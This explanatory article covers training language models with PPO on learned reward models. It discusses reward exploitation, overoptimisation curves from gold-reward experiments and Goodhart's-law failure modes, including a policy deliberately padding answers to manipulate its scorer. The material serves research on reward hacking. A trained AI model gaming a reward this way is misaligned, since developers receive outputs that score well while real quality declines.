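# Training PPO on a learned reward: clipping, entropy and GAE settings, and reward exploitation

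## What it means to run PPO on a learned reward

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts and receives a number called the reward, and the algorithm makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. In a board game, the rules determine the reward. Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, so developers often train a second model on human judgements and use its output as the reward. That output is called a learned reward, or proxy. The true reward is what the developers want, which they usually can't measure during training.

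The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the judgements are comparisons between pairs of responses. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT, and many early projects built on PPO because people in the field largely knew that OpenAI had used a variant of it.

PPO trains a language model to write responses that get higher scores from the reward model. Where the reward model is wrong, scores can rise without the responses getting any better, which researchers call reward exploitation or reward hacking. PPO's settings affect how quickly this happens and what form it takes.

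### The basic terms, for a model that writes summaries

A language model that writes a one-sentence summary of a Reddit post is a policy. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and choosing a token is an action. The model receives one score, when the summary is complete, and no separate reward for the earlier tokens.

The return from a given token is the sum of all rewards from there to the end. Many other applications of reinforcement learning give later rewards less weight than immediate ones. Lambert reports that virtually all RLHF implementations skip this discounting, because the score applies to the whole response and there is no principled reason to give early tokens less weight. So if the finished summary scores 3.9, every token in it has a return of 3.9, ignoring any penalties.

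That signal is crude, since some of those tokens were presumably better choices than others. PPO therefore trains a second network, the critic, which uses the text so far to predict the return. A token's advantage is how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. Suppose the critic predicted 3.0 after the first five words and the final return was 3.9. If the estimate uses the full observed return, the next token has an advantage of 0.9, and PPO raises its probability; if the advantage were negative, PPO would lower it. The critic's prediction also changes as the summary grows, and a jump after a particular token suggests that the token deserves the credit.

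### Learning the reward from comparisons or demonstrations

To learn from comparisons, developers show people a prompt *x* with two responses and record which one they prefer. Call the preferred response *y_w* and the rejected one *y_l*. The reward model *r* is usually a pretrained language model with its word-predicting output layer replaced by a layer that outputs one number. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests, links those numbers to choices. It puts the probability that a person prefers *y_w* at σ(*r*(*x*, *y_w*) − *r*(*x*, *y_l*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Equal scores mean an even chance, a gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

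−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y_w*) − *r*(*x*, *y_l*)).

This loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't set a zero point or a common scale across prompts. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source implementation, shows two summaries sampled during a training run. One, about being in love with a friend, scored 3.92, and the other, about taking revenge with a loud song, scored 6.84. Because the summaries are for different prompts, the higher score doesn't show that the second is better. The arbitrary offset does PPO little harm, because the critic can learn it for each prompt and the advantage calculation then subtracts it.

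In principle, the size of the gap between two responses' scores reflects how consistently people prefer one to the other. But with a single label per pair, a reward model that already ranks every training pair correctly can lower its loss further just by widening all the gaps. Larger gaps make any fixed penalty on the policy weaker by comparison.

The most serious omission in the loss is that it does not directly constrain the scores of responses unlike any in the dataset. Those scores depend on how the network happens to generalise, which accuracy on held-out pairs only partly checks. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, trained reward models for 1,000 steps and found that accuracy after 200 steps was already comparable to accuracy after a full pass through the data. But the results were unsatisfactory when they started PPO from the 200-step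 model, and they concluded that accuracy alone is not a sufficient criterion for a reward model.

Demonstrations are examples of the behaviour itself, such as summaries by skilled writers, without rankings. Supervised fine-tuning copies them directly. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead looks for a reward function that would explain them, meaning one under which the demonstrated behaviour does better than the alternatives. Many IRL methods alternate between adjusting the reward so that the demonstrations score above the policy's current attempts and training the policy on the adjusted reward. However, many reward functions explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal, including the demonstrations, so each method needs a further assumption to choose among the candidates.

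### One iteration of PPO

With a reward model in hand, training repeats the same loop, often thousands of times. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, sets it out in roughly this order:

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts, typically 256 to 1,024 of them, and the current policy writes a response to each. The program stores the probability that the policy gave to each token.
2. The reward model reads each finished response and returns one score.
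3. The program subtracts the KL penalty. A frozen copy of the starting policy, the reference policy, computes how probable the same tokens would have been before training, and the program charges the current policy for the difference. The charge falls token by token, while the score from step 2 lands on the last token.
4. The critic's predictions and these adjusted rewards go into generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which gives every token its own advantage.
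5. The program makes several passes, or epochs, over the batch, usually two to six. Each gradient step raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages, lowers the probability of the others, and moves the critic's predictions closer to the estimated returns.
6. The program discards the batch, and the updated policy writes a new one.

To illustrate step 3 with made-up numbers, suppose the summary scores 3.9 and its log-probability is 10 nats (units of the natural logarithm) higher under the current policy than under the reference policy. With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, the penalty is 0.5 and the total reward is 3.4. The critic learns to predict this lower figure.

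Step 5 reuses data that a slightly older policy generated. PPO measures how far the current policy has moved from that older one with the probability ratio, which is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The ratio is exactly 1 at the first gradient step and drifts as updates accumulate. Clipping limits how much this drift can increase PPO's objective.

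In this loop, human judgements influence training only through the score in step 2. The advantages and the critic's targets both come from that score, so even a critic that predicts the learned reward perfectly provides no independent information about whether a summary is good.

RLHF with PPO holds four models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic. Training updates only the policy and the critic. Lambert estimates that each model takes about 14 GB at 7 billion parameters and 16-bit precision, so the four take about 56 GB, not counting gradients or optimiser state. Some implementations save memory by sharing most of the network between the policy and the critic.

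Four settings of this loop matter most for reward exploitation.

- The clip range sets how far the probability ratio may move from 1 before PPO stops gaining from further movement in the same direction.
- GAE lambda sets how much each advantage relies on observed returns and how much on the critic's predictions.
- The entropy bonus adds to the objective when the policy spreads its probability over more tokens, which slows its narrowing to a few stock ways of writing.
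- The KL penalty sets the price of moving away from the reference policy, however many batches the movement takes.

Hugging Face's PPO trainer defaults to a clip range of 0.2, a GAE lambda of 0.95, a KL coefficient of 0.05 and four epochs per batch. It logs the policy's entropy but has no coefficient for an entropy bonus.

### Instability and exploitation

Some PPO runs fail because the optimisation breaks down. Updates overshoot, or the critic predicts so badly that the advantages are mostly noise, and the learned reward stalls or collapses. These failures tend to be visible in the logs. Hugging Face advises that the average probability ratio should stay near 1.0, and that values like 2.0 or 0.1 mean the policy is changing too much between updates. Lambert draws the same conclusion when clipping affects more than half of the tokens.

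The critic often causes problems in PPO training. *EasyPPO* (2026) traces critic instability to the handling of responses that run over the length limit and to returns that are much noisier for some prompts than for others. Its remedies, which include smaller critic batches and a regression that corrects for the noise, improved training on coding, mathematics and search tasks. *T1* (2026), on agents that work in a computer terminal, describes training the critic for a full pass through a task set before the first policy update. Both papers concern tasks whose outcomes a program can largely check, where most of the difficulty is in making the optimiser work better.

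A run can also look healthy by the usual optimisation measures and still produce a worse policy. Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese-language model with plain PPO on a reward model they had fitted to human comparisons. The training loss converged stably and the reward rose, but human raters and GPT-4 did not judge responses with higher rewards to be better. The policy had settled into patterns that drew abnormally high scores, and its responses had become uniformly longer and more predictable.

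According to Hugging Face's documentation, its main reward metric, the learned reward minus the KL penalty, should keep rising if training works as intended. A falling curve indicates trouble with the optimisation, but a rising one can reflect either good training or exploitation, and telling them apart requires an evaluation independent of the learned reward. Hugging Face ran such an evaluation after using PPO to train a 1-billion-parameter summariser on a learned reward. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred the PPO model's summaries 64.7% of the time, against 33.0% for the fine-tuned model it started from. This is decent evidence of real improvement, although the judge is also a language model and makes errors.

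Unstable training and errors in the reward model need different fixes. A better critic or a lower learning rate can stabilise a run, but neither corrects the reward model, and a more reliable optimiser may exploit its errors more reliably. The two problems do overlap in practice. Zheng and colleagues discuss the collapse into fixed patterns as part of PPO's instability, and a policy that changes a lot in a few updates will soon produce text quite unlike the reward model's training data.

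### PPO beside GRPO and DPO in 2026

PPO is no longer the default choice for training language models. Its main rival is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from DeepSeek that doesn't use a critic. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and usually divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage for every token in that response. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) write in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that the open-source community largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, because critics used memory, added complexity and gave unreliable value estimates. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes PPO as previously dominant and says recent work favours critic-free methods. Hugging Face now keeps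 its PPO trainer in the "experimental" part of its library.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also drops the separate reward model. It rewrites the Bradley-Terry loss, replacing the reward with the policy's own probabilities relative to the reference policy's, and trains directly on the preference pairs. This leaves no sampling loop and no separate scorer to exploit. However, the responses in those pairs generally come from another model or an earlier version of the policy, and *S³-R1* (2026) notes that methods of this type frequently degrade for that reason. DPO also fits the same kind of human comparisons as an RLHF reward model, so any labeller biases remain in the data.

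Some recent work has returned to using critics, mostly to train agents on long tasks. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the Chinese developer Z.ai switched from GRPO to PPO for its model GLM-5.2 because the attempts ran so long that the team had to split them into pieces, which it could not easily average within a group. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also replaces GRPO's groups with single attempts and a learned value model.

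Wei and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, with more than 1,200 training runs. PPO generally did better when each update used few attempts, and GRPO matched or beat it as the batches grew. On terminal tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512 in about a quarter of the GPU time (91 GPU-hours against 342), though with only one training run per setting. At 2,048 attempts the two performed equally well, and GRPO used less compute.

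All of those runs used rewards that a program could compute: correct answers in mathematics, hidden tests for the terminal agents, and the simulator's reward in the control tasks. They show which method estimates the direction of higher reward more efficiently when the reward is sound. With a learned reward, a better estimate of that direction also leads the policy more efficiently to the reward model's mistakes. Removing the critic does not prevent this by itself, because GRPO run on a learned reward optimizes the same flawed score.

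## How the true reward rises and then falls as PPO optimises the learned one

Training on a learned reward usually improves the policy at first and then makes it worse. To find the turning point, researchers have to judge the policy's real quality repeatedly during training, which is slow and expensive with human judges. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers optimised summarisers against a reward model to varying degrees and asked labellers to compare the output with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

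### A gold reward model in place of human judges

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a large, fixed "gold" reward model and treated its score as the true reward. This made the measurement cheap enough to repeat over many runs.

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers held out 10% of the pairs and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. PPO then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, using one of these smaller models as the learned reward. The gold model scored the policy's responses during training, but PPO's updates did not use these scores. The researchers left the KL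 penalty out of these runs because it had widened the gap between the learned and gold rewards in a separate test.

The researchers also tried best-of-n sampling, which draws *n* responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, without changing the policy's weights. To make runs comparable, they shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

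With both methods the gold reward rose, peaked and fell, while the learned reward went on rising.

One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten responses, a 12-million-parameter reward model selected "A sponge", which had a learned score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From a hundred, it selected a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a learned score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it selected a sentence about potholes, with a learned score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The gold score is this erratic on single prompts, and it rises and falls smoothly only when averaged over many. The gold model is also fallible, since it scored the pothole sentence above "A sponge", the usual answer to the riddle.

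Gao and colleagues measured the damage from the gap between the learned reward and the gold reward, but not the gap between the gold reward and what people want. They call this the main limitation of the work. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another. If the learned and gold models share an error, the policy can exploit it without lowering the gold score.

### The formula and its peak

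The horizontal axis of their plots is the policy's distance from its starting point. They measure it with the KL divergence, which is the log-probability difference behind the KL penalty, averaged over responses that the current policy writes. Because this quantity behaves like a squared distance, the formulas use its square root, *d*. For PPO, the gold reward follows

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*),

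and for best-of-n sampling it follows

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*).

The constants α and β come from fitting each curve. Roughly, α sets how fast the true reward rises, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain.

To find PPO's peak, differentiate. The slope is α − β log *d* − β, which is zero when log *d* = α/β − 1. So the peak lies at

*d_peak* = exp(α/β − 1),

and the true reward there is β × *d_peak*. Take invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.4. Then *d_peak* = exp(1.5) = 4.48, which is a KL divergence of about 20 nats, and the true reward at the peak is 1.79. The whole curve looks like this:

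| KL divergence (nats) | *d* | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.48 | 1.79 |
| 49 | 7.00 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.18 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 14.14 | −0.84 |

The true reward stays within about 6% of its peak between 9 and 36 nats, so a developer who stops a little early or late loses little.

Whatever the coefficients, *R* returns to zero at *d* = exp(α/β), which is *e* (about 2.7) times *d_peak*. In the runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so *d* grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. By this formula, if such a run peaks after 1,000 steps, its policy is no better after about 2,700 steps than it was before PPO started.

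The PPO formula is wrong near *d* = 0 because it implies an infinitely steep start. The versions tested without this flaw fitted or extrapolated worse.

The evidence for the best-of-*n* formula is stronger than for the PPO one. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing data up to *n* = 1,000, or about 6 nats, then tested its predictions up to *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats. For PPO, they fitted the coefficients on the early part of each curve and checked them against the later part, but they had already seen that kind of data when they chose the formula.

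A later study gives some reason for caution about the logarithm in the PPO formula. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained summarisers with DPO and two related methods, which have no separate reward model. They used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. Quality again rose and then fell with distance, and in the runs allowed to move furthest it often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The PPO formula fitted these curves well, but so did a quadratic in *d*, the shape of the best-of-n formula, so the rise and fall is much better established than the exact equation for it.

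### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the true reward began to fall. In the PPO runs, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across all reward-model sizes and vary only β. As the reward model grew, β fell smoothly, approximately with the logarithm of the parameter count.

Because β sits inside an exponential, lowering it slightly has a large effect. In the example above, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41 and raises the true reward there from 1.79 to 2.24. A developer who switches to a better reward model but keeps the old stopping point would miss part of that gain, and with a worse reward model the same stopping point could be well past the peak.

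More comparison data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, though α and β changed less regularly than they did with reward-model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Making four passes over 2,000 comparisons instead of one lowered the validation loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, against a chance level of 0.693, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Larger reward models did not need noticeably less data to pass the threshold. The researchers note that this contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be a quirk of the setup.

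They also suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would hold up equally well under optimisation, regardless of how they reached that loss. Their evidence was weak, and newer evidence suggests otherwise. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied reward models that read two stories and name the better one, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. The reasoning models agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold model on a fixed set of stories. But when both kinds supplied the preferences for training a policy, the direct-answer models produced the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. In one run with a reasoning model, the policy's gold rating reached 803 on an Elo scale and then dropped to 501. These runs used an online version of DPO, and the two kinds of reward model were also trained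 differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Still, accuracy on a fixed test set did not predict which reward model would train the better policy. Zheng and colleagues had the same problem with PPO.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and saw no sign that the larger one exploited the reward model's errors sooner. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from training, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between learned and gold reward. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are small by current standards.

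PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* sampling to reach the same gold reward, and also more before over-optimisation lowered that reward by the same amount. Best-of-*n* only reweights responses that the starting policy already produces, and its KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 nats for *n* = 1000. Each PPO step builds on the last, and some of the movement is unrelated to the reward. For instance, a policy can shift towards different phrasings, which adds KL divergence without affecting either reward. KL divergences under PPO are therefore not comparable to those under other methods. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against learned reward, though PPO started with a larger gap between the two rewards and reached a higher gold peak.

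### One set of PPO settings

All of these PPO results come from nearly the same configuration. Gao and colleagues used batches of 256, a clip range of 0.2 and a GAE lambda of 0.95; the last two are also Hugging Face's defaults. They write that they mostly kept PPO's default settings and that other settings might produce different trends.

The fitted α and β therefore describe a reward model together with one way of running PPO. A tighter clip range might only make the policy travel the same curve more slowly, or it might lead the policy towards different responses, with a higher or lower peak in true reward. Changing GAE lambda or the entropy bonus could also have either effect. We can't tell which from these experiments because they didn't vary those settings.

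There is also no run in which PPO trained directly on the gold reward. Such a run would show whether the policy deteriorates simply because PPO trains for too long.

*(N, K)-Puzzle* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to that comparison, on a task where a program can compute the true reward. The policy receives *N* numbers and must combine them with arithmetic to reach a target *K*. For the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 6 and a target of 24, one correct answer is 4 + 6 = 10, 10 − 2 = 8, 8 × 3 = 24. The true reward is 1 for a correct solution, 0.1 for correct format alone, and 0 otherwise. The policy was a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. After supervised training, it solved 43.5% of new puzzles of familiar types and 8.8% of puzzles with unfamiliar combinations of *N* and *K*.

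The researchers then trained a reward model on the policy's own attempts, labelled with the true reward. On familiar puzzles, using the reward model to choose the best of five attempts gave 60% correct, close to the 61.9% achieved with the true reward. On unfamiliar puzzles the gap was larger, and it widened with more attempts. The best of 20 was correct 12.7% of the time with the reward model and 26.9% with the true reward. More attempts made it more likely that the reward model would score a bad answer too highly and select it.

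PPO on the true reward kept improving the policy throughout training, on both kinds of puzzle. PPO on the learned reward improved it for about 2,500 steps, then accuracy fell below its starting level. In another run on the learned reward, with no restraint on the policy, accuracy dropped quickly to zero. The reward model gave high scores to some wrong answers from that run. One attempt to reach 24 ended at 22 and scored 3.28, while one of the correct answers scored 6.03.

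This is good evidence that errors in the reward caused the fall, but the two runs also differed in other settings. The run on the learned reward had a learning rate ten times lower (1e-6 against 1e-5), a clip range of 0.1 instead of 0.15, and batches almost nine times as large. It also applied a penalty of 40 to any response containing a token to which the starting model gave a low probability. Most of these differences should make training more cautious, so they are unlikely to explain the collapse. The learned-reward run's discount factor was also lower, at 0.93 against 0.99, which weakens the signal to early tokens and could have hurt performance. Both runs used a GAE lambda of 1.0 and an entropy coefficient of 0.04, so the study does not show the effect of changing either.

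A similar divergence appears with rewards based on written rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions improved on both the training rubric and a separate gold evaluation until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The training score then rose to 72% while the gold score declined, and by step 600 the policy was worse than it had been at step 240.

### Why the true reward falls

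Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people use it as a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of at least four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Answer length, an example from Gao and colleagues, shows how they differ.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus random error that has nothing to do with length or anything else. The responses with the highest scores are then partly good and partly lucky, so their true quality is lower than their scores suggest. Write *X* for the true reward of a response, *Z* for an independent error, and *X* + *Z* for the learned reward. If *X* and *Z* both follow normal distributions and a response's learned reward is *g* points above average, its expected true reward is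 above average by

*g* × Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)).

The fraction at the end is the share of any gain in learned reward that is also a gain in true reward. If the true reward has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.25, the share is 1/1.25, or 80%. A response whose learned reward is 2 points above average then has, on average, a true reward 1.6 points above average. This follows from ordinary regression, because the best linear prediction of *X* from *X* + *Z* has a slope equal to their covariance, Var(*X*), divided by the variance of *X* + *Z*. Gao and colleagues also prove an approximate version for errors that are narrowly bounded but not necessarily normal.

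Since the share is never negative, this kind of noise can shrink the average gain in true reward as the learned reward rises, but it cannot turn that gain into a loss. The observed true-reward curves do turn down, so either something else must cause the decline or the errors must break the assumptions.

Heavy-tailed errors, where very large errors are less rare, do break them. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, in which the measure is the goal plus a discrepancy. It finds only a weak form of Goodhart's law when the discrepancies are normally distributed. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. The highest scores then come mostly from responses with very large errors.

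Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation leaves the range where the learned reward was accurate. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, the reward model learns to reward length. PPO then produces answers longer than any in the training data. Eventually the extra length stops helping or starts to annoy readers, but the learned reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues saw such very long answers in other experiments. They think extremal effects explain most of both the downturn and β. On that reading, β falls with reward-model size because larger reward models generalise better to unfamiliar text. The noise would show up in α, as a gap between the slopes of the learned and true rewards that is there from the start.

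With causal Goodhart, length correlates with quality in the data but doesn't cause it. Well-informed writers, for example, may give answers that are both longer and better. A reward model that has learned to reward length will then favour padding, which adds no information. In an experiment like this one, the effect would look much like noise, in that part of the gain in learned reward would not appear in the true reward.

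Adversarial Goodhart requires a policy that actively manipulates the reward model. For example, the policy might infer that the reward model favours length and pad its answers to raise its score. Gao and colleagues did not expect such manipulation from the models they used, and they warn that their formulas may not hold for models capable of it.

*Embedded Agency* calls regressional errors the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct for noise. If 80% of the gain is real, a developer can discount every score accordingly. In the simple model with one noise level, the discount doesn't change the ranking of responses, so PPO would still train the policy towards the same ones. Extremal errors are harder to anticipate, because the reward model's training data contains few examples of the text on which the model fails.

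### How much improvement a preference dataset can support

Gao and colleagues never found a clean law for the effect of data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With *M* comparisons and a policy that may move at most *K* nats from its starting point, they find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*).

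Allowing the policy to move further can help while *K* is less than log *M*, but once *K* exceeds log *M*, the data can't support further improvement.

Their theoretical model is deliberately simple. There is a large set of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability *p*. The comparisons involve pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and the starting policy also ignores reward. Under these assumptions, no policy can gain more than

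σ√(2 min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*))).

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. The first uses only *K*. A standard inequality from information theory limits how much the average of any quantity can rise when a distribution moves by *K* nats. For normally distributed rewards, it limits the gain to *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2 for every positive *t*. This bound is smallest at *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, where it equals σ√(2*K*).

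The second bound uses only the data. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses, of which about 2*pM* are admissible for a given prompt. Nothing can be learned from the comparisons about any other response, so choosing one outside this set gives an average reward. At best, the policy can pick the top response among the 2*pM*, and the maximum of 2*pM* normal variables grows only as the square root of the logarithm of 2*pM*.

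Extra data therefore raises the ceiling slowly. With σ = 1 and *p* = 0.01, the data bound is 3.72 for 50,000 comparisons and 5.26 for 50 million. The KL divergence needed to use all of the data rises from about 7 nats to about 14.

The paper also shows that a policy can come close to the upper bound. Comparing every pair among about √(2*M*) responses reveals their full ranking. The policy then draws a random subset of about *e^K* admissible responses from these and picks the best, which uses at most *K* nats. For large *M* and *K*, the result is within a factor of √2 of the bound. However, the learned reward in this construction is the exact expected true reward given the data, so optimising it further never lowers the true reward on average. A neural reward model has no such guarantee. The theory explains why gains level off, but the decline must come from errors of the kind described above.

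The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward model. For each of 1,000 prompts, it compared 300 pairs of responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, giving 300,000 comparisons. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For 128 new prompts, they then applied best-of-*n* sampling with up to 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold reward each reward model achieved at any *n*.

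With noiseless labels, √log *M* explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest reward model it explained 99.2%, compared with 99.0% for log *M*, 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. The difference between √log *M* and log *M* was not statistically significant for that model, but √log *M* fit significantly better for the two larger ones. Adding realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, reduced the fit to between 94.7% and 96.3%, and log *M* then fit slightly better for the smallest model. The data clearly rule out gains proportional to *M* or √*M*, but are less decisive about whether gains follow √log *M* or log *M*.

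The setup limits what these results mean for PPO. Aouad and colleagues located each peak with the gold reward, which a developer doesn't have, so the results give the best gain available under perfect stopping. They tested only best-of-n sampling and policy tilting, which gives more weight to high-scoring responses from a fixed pool to compute what a KL-penalised policy would ideally do. Neither method trains a policy, so neither involves clipping, a critic or an entropy bonus. The researchers leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

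## Which errors in a learned reward a policy can exploit

When a reward model scores a bad response too high, PPO makes that response more common, so training concentrates the policy on overrated responses even when the test set contains hardly any of them. Scoring a good response too low does far less damage, because PPO makes that response rarer and the policy loses only one way of doing well.

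### One wrong score in a thousand

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses and the starting policy picks among them at random. For 999 of them, the true rewards are spaced evenly from 0 to 1 and the learned reward equals the true reward. The remaining response is a confident fabrication with a true reward of 0 and a learned reward of 2.

On test data from the starting policy, this reward model scores 99.9% of responses correctly, with an average error of 0.002. It ranks at least 99.8% of pairs correctly, since only one pair in 500 includes the fabrication. But the policy that maximises the learned reward writes the fabrication every time, so its true reward is 0, compared with 0.5 for choosing at random.

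The opposite error would barely lower the true reward. If the reward model gave the best response a 0 and scored everything else correctly, the optimal policy would choose the second-best response, whose true reward would be about 0.999.

The damage from the fabrication builds up gradually. In the table below, the policy chooses each response with probability proportional to exp(*k* × learned reward), so a larger *k* means stronger optimisation.

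| *k* | Probability of the fabrication | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 1.7% | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 6.0% | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 18% | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 43% | 1.32 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 71% | 1.66 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 96% | 1.95 | 0.04 |

A single wrong score is enough to produce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Up to about *k* = 3, the policy gains more from the 999 correct scores than it loses from the wrong one.

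The average absolute error on the test data, ε, limits the error a policy can exploit. Let *D*(*y*) be the probability of response *y* in that data. The error on a single response can be as large as ε/*D*(*y*), which for the fabrication is 0.002/0.001 = 2. For a policy π, the average error can be up to *C* × ε, where *C* is the largest value of π(*y*)/*D*(*y*). The starting policy has *C* = 1, so its average error is the same as the test error. A policy that always writes the fabrication has *C* = 1,000.

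Regret is the true reward that a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. If the learned reward has an average error of ε on the data, and every response has a probability of at least *d* in the data, the policy that maximises the learned reward has a regret of at most ε/*d*. That policy chooses another response over the best one only if the errors on the two responses add up to at least the difference in their true rewards, and the average error limits that sum to ε/*d*. A low enough average error therefore guarantees low regret, but it is unattainable for text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens and no dataset gives all of them a meaningful probability. Fluri and colleagues conclude in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

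More data does not necessarily remove the problem. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues for rewards that are linear in known features. In this setting, the standard fit to Bradley-Terry comparisons converges to the true reward, but a policy trained on that fit can still fail.

PPO can exploit an error only if the policy samples a response that triggers it. A policy that wrote 512 responses to the prompt above would have about a 40% chance of producing the fabrication at least once. Real batches usually contain only one or a few responses per prompt, so many isolated errors probably go undiscovered. Errors that recur across prompts are much easier to find. If a reward model overrates long answers on every prompt, every batch contains many longer and shorter responses whose scores differ because of the error, and PPO can exploit that difference from the first update.

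### Accuracy on text the policy doesn't write

In practice, the test data often comes from models other than the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests how much this matters, using five reward models trained for the same 2.8-billion-parameter policy. A strong public reward model served as the gold reward. The share of training pairs that came from the policy itself ranged from none to all, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

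The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback ranked 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy. The one trained only on the policy's pairs ranked 63.0% of UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs correctly. Choosing between them with a benchmark built from UltraFeedback would have selected the one that was less accurate on the policy's text. Policies trained with reward models that had high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's responses learned poorly and tended to hack the reward.

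These runs used RLOO, a simpler policy-gradient method without a critic, instead of PPO. The reward models also differed in the variance of their scores for responses from the starting policy, which was 0.630 for the model trained on the policy's pairs and 0.314 for the one trained on UltraFeedback. Low variance alone slows learning, because policy-gradient methods learn from score differences between responses that the policy writes.

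Razin and colleagues prove a version of this. If *V* is the average variance of the learned reward under the starting policy, raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes at least a constant times *V*^(−1/3). A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitesimally small steps. In the experiments, the policy improved more slowly when trained on a reward model with perfect rankings but compressed scores than when trained on less accurate ones. During the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward could even raise the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and could fall.

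In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) looked at the same question with PPO. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and most of its tasks require the reward model to pick the one good response out of four. They first used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions.

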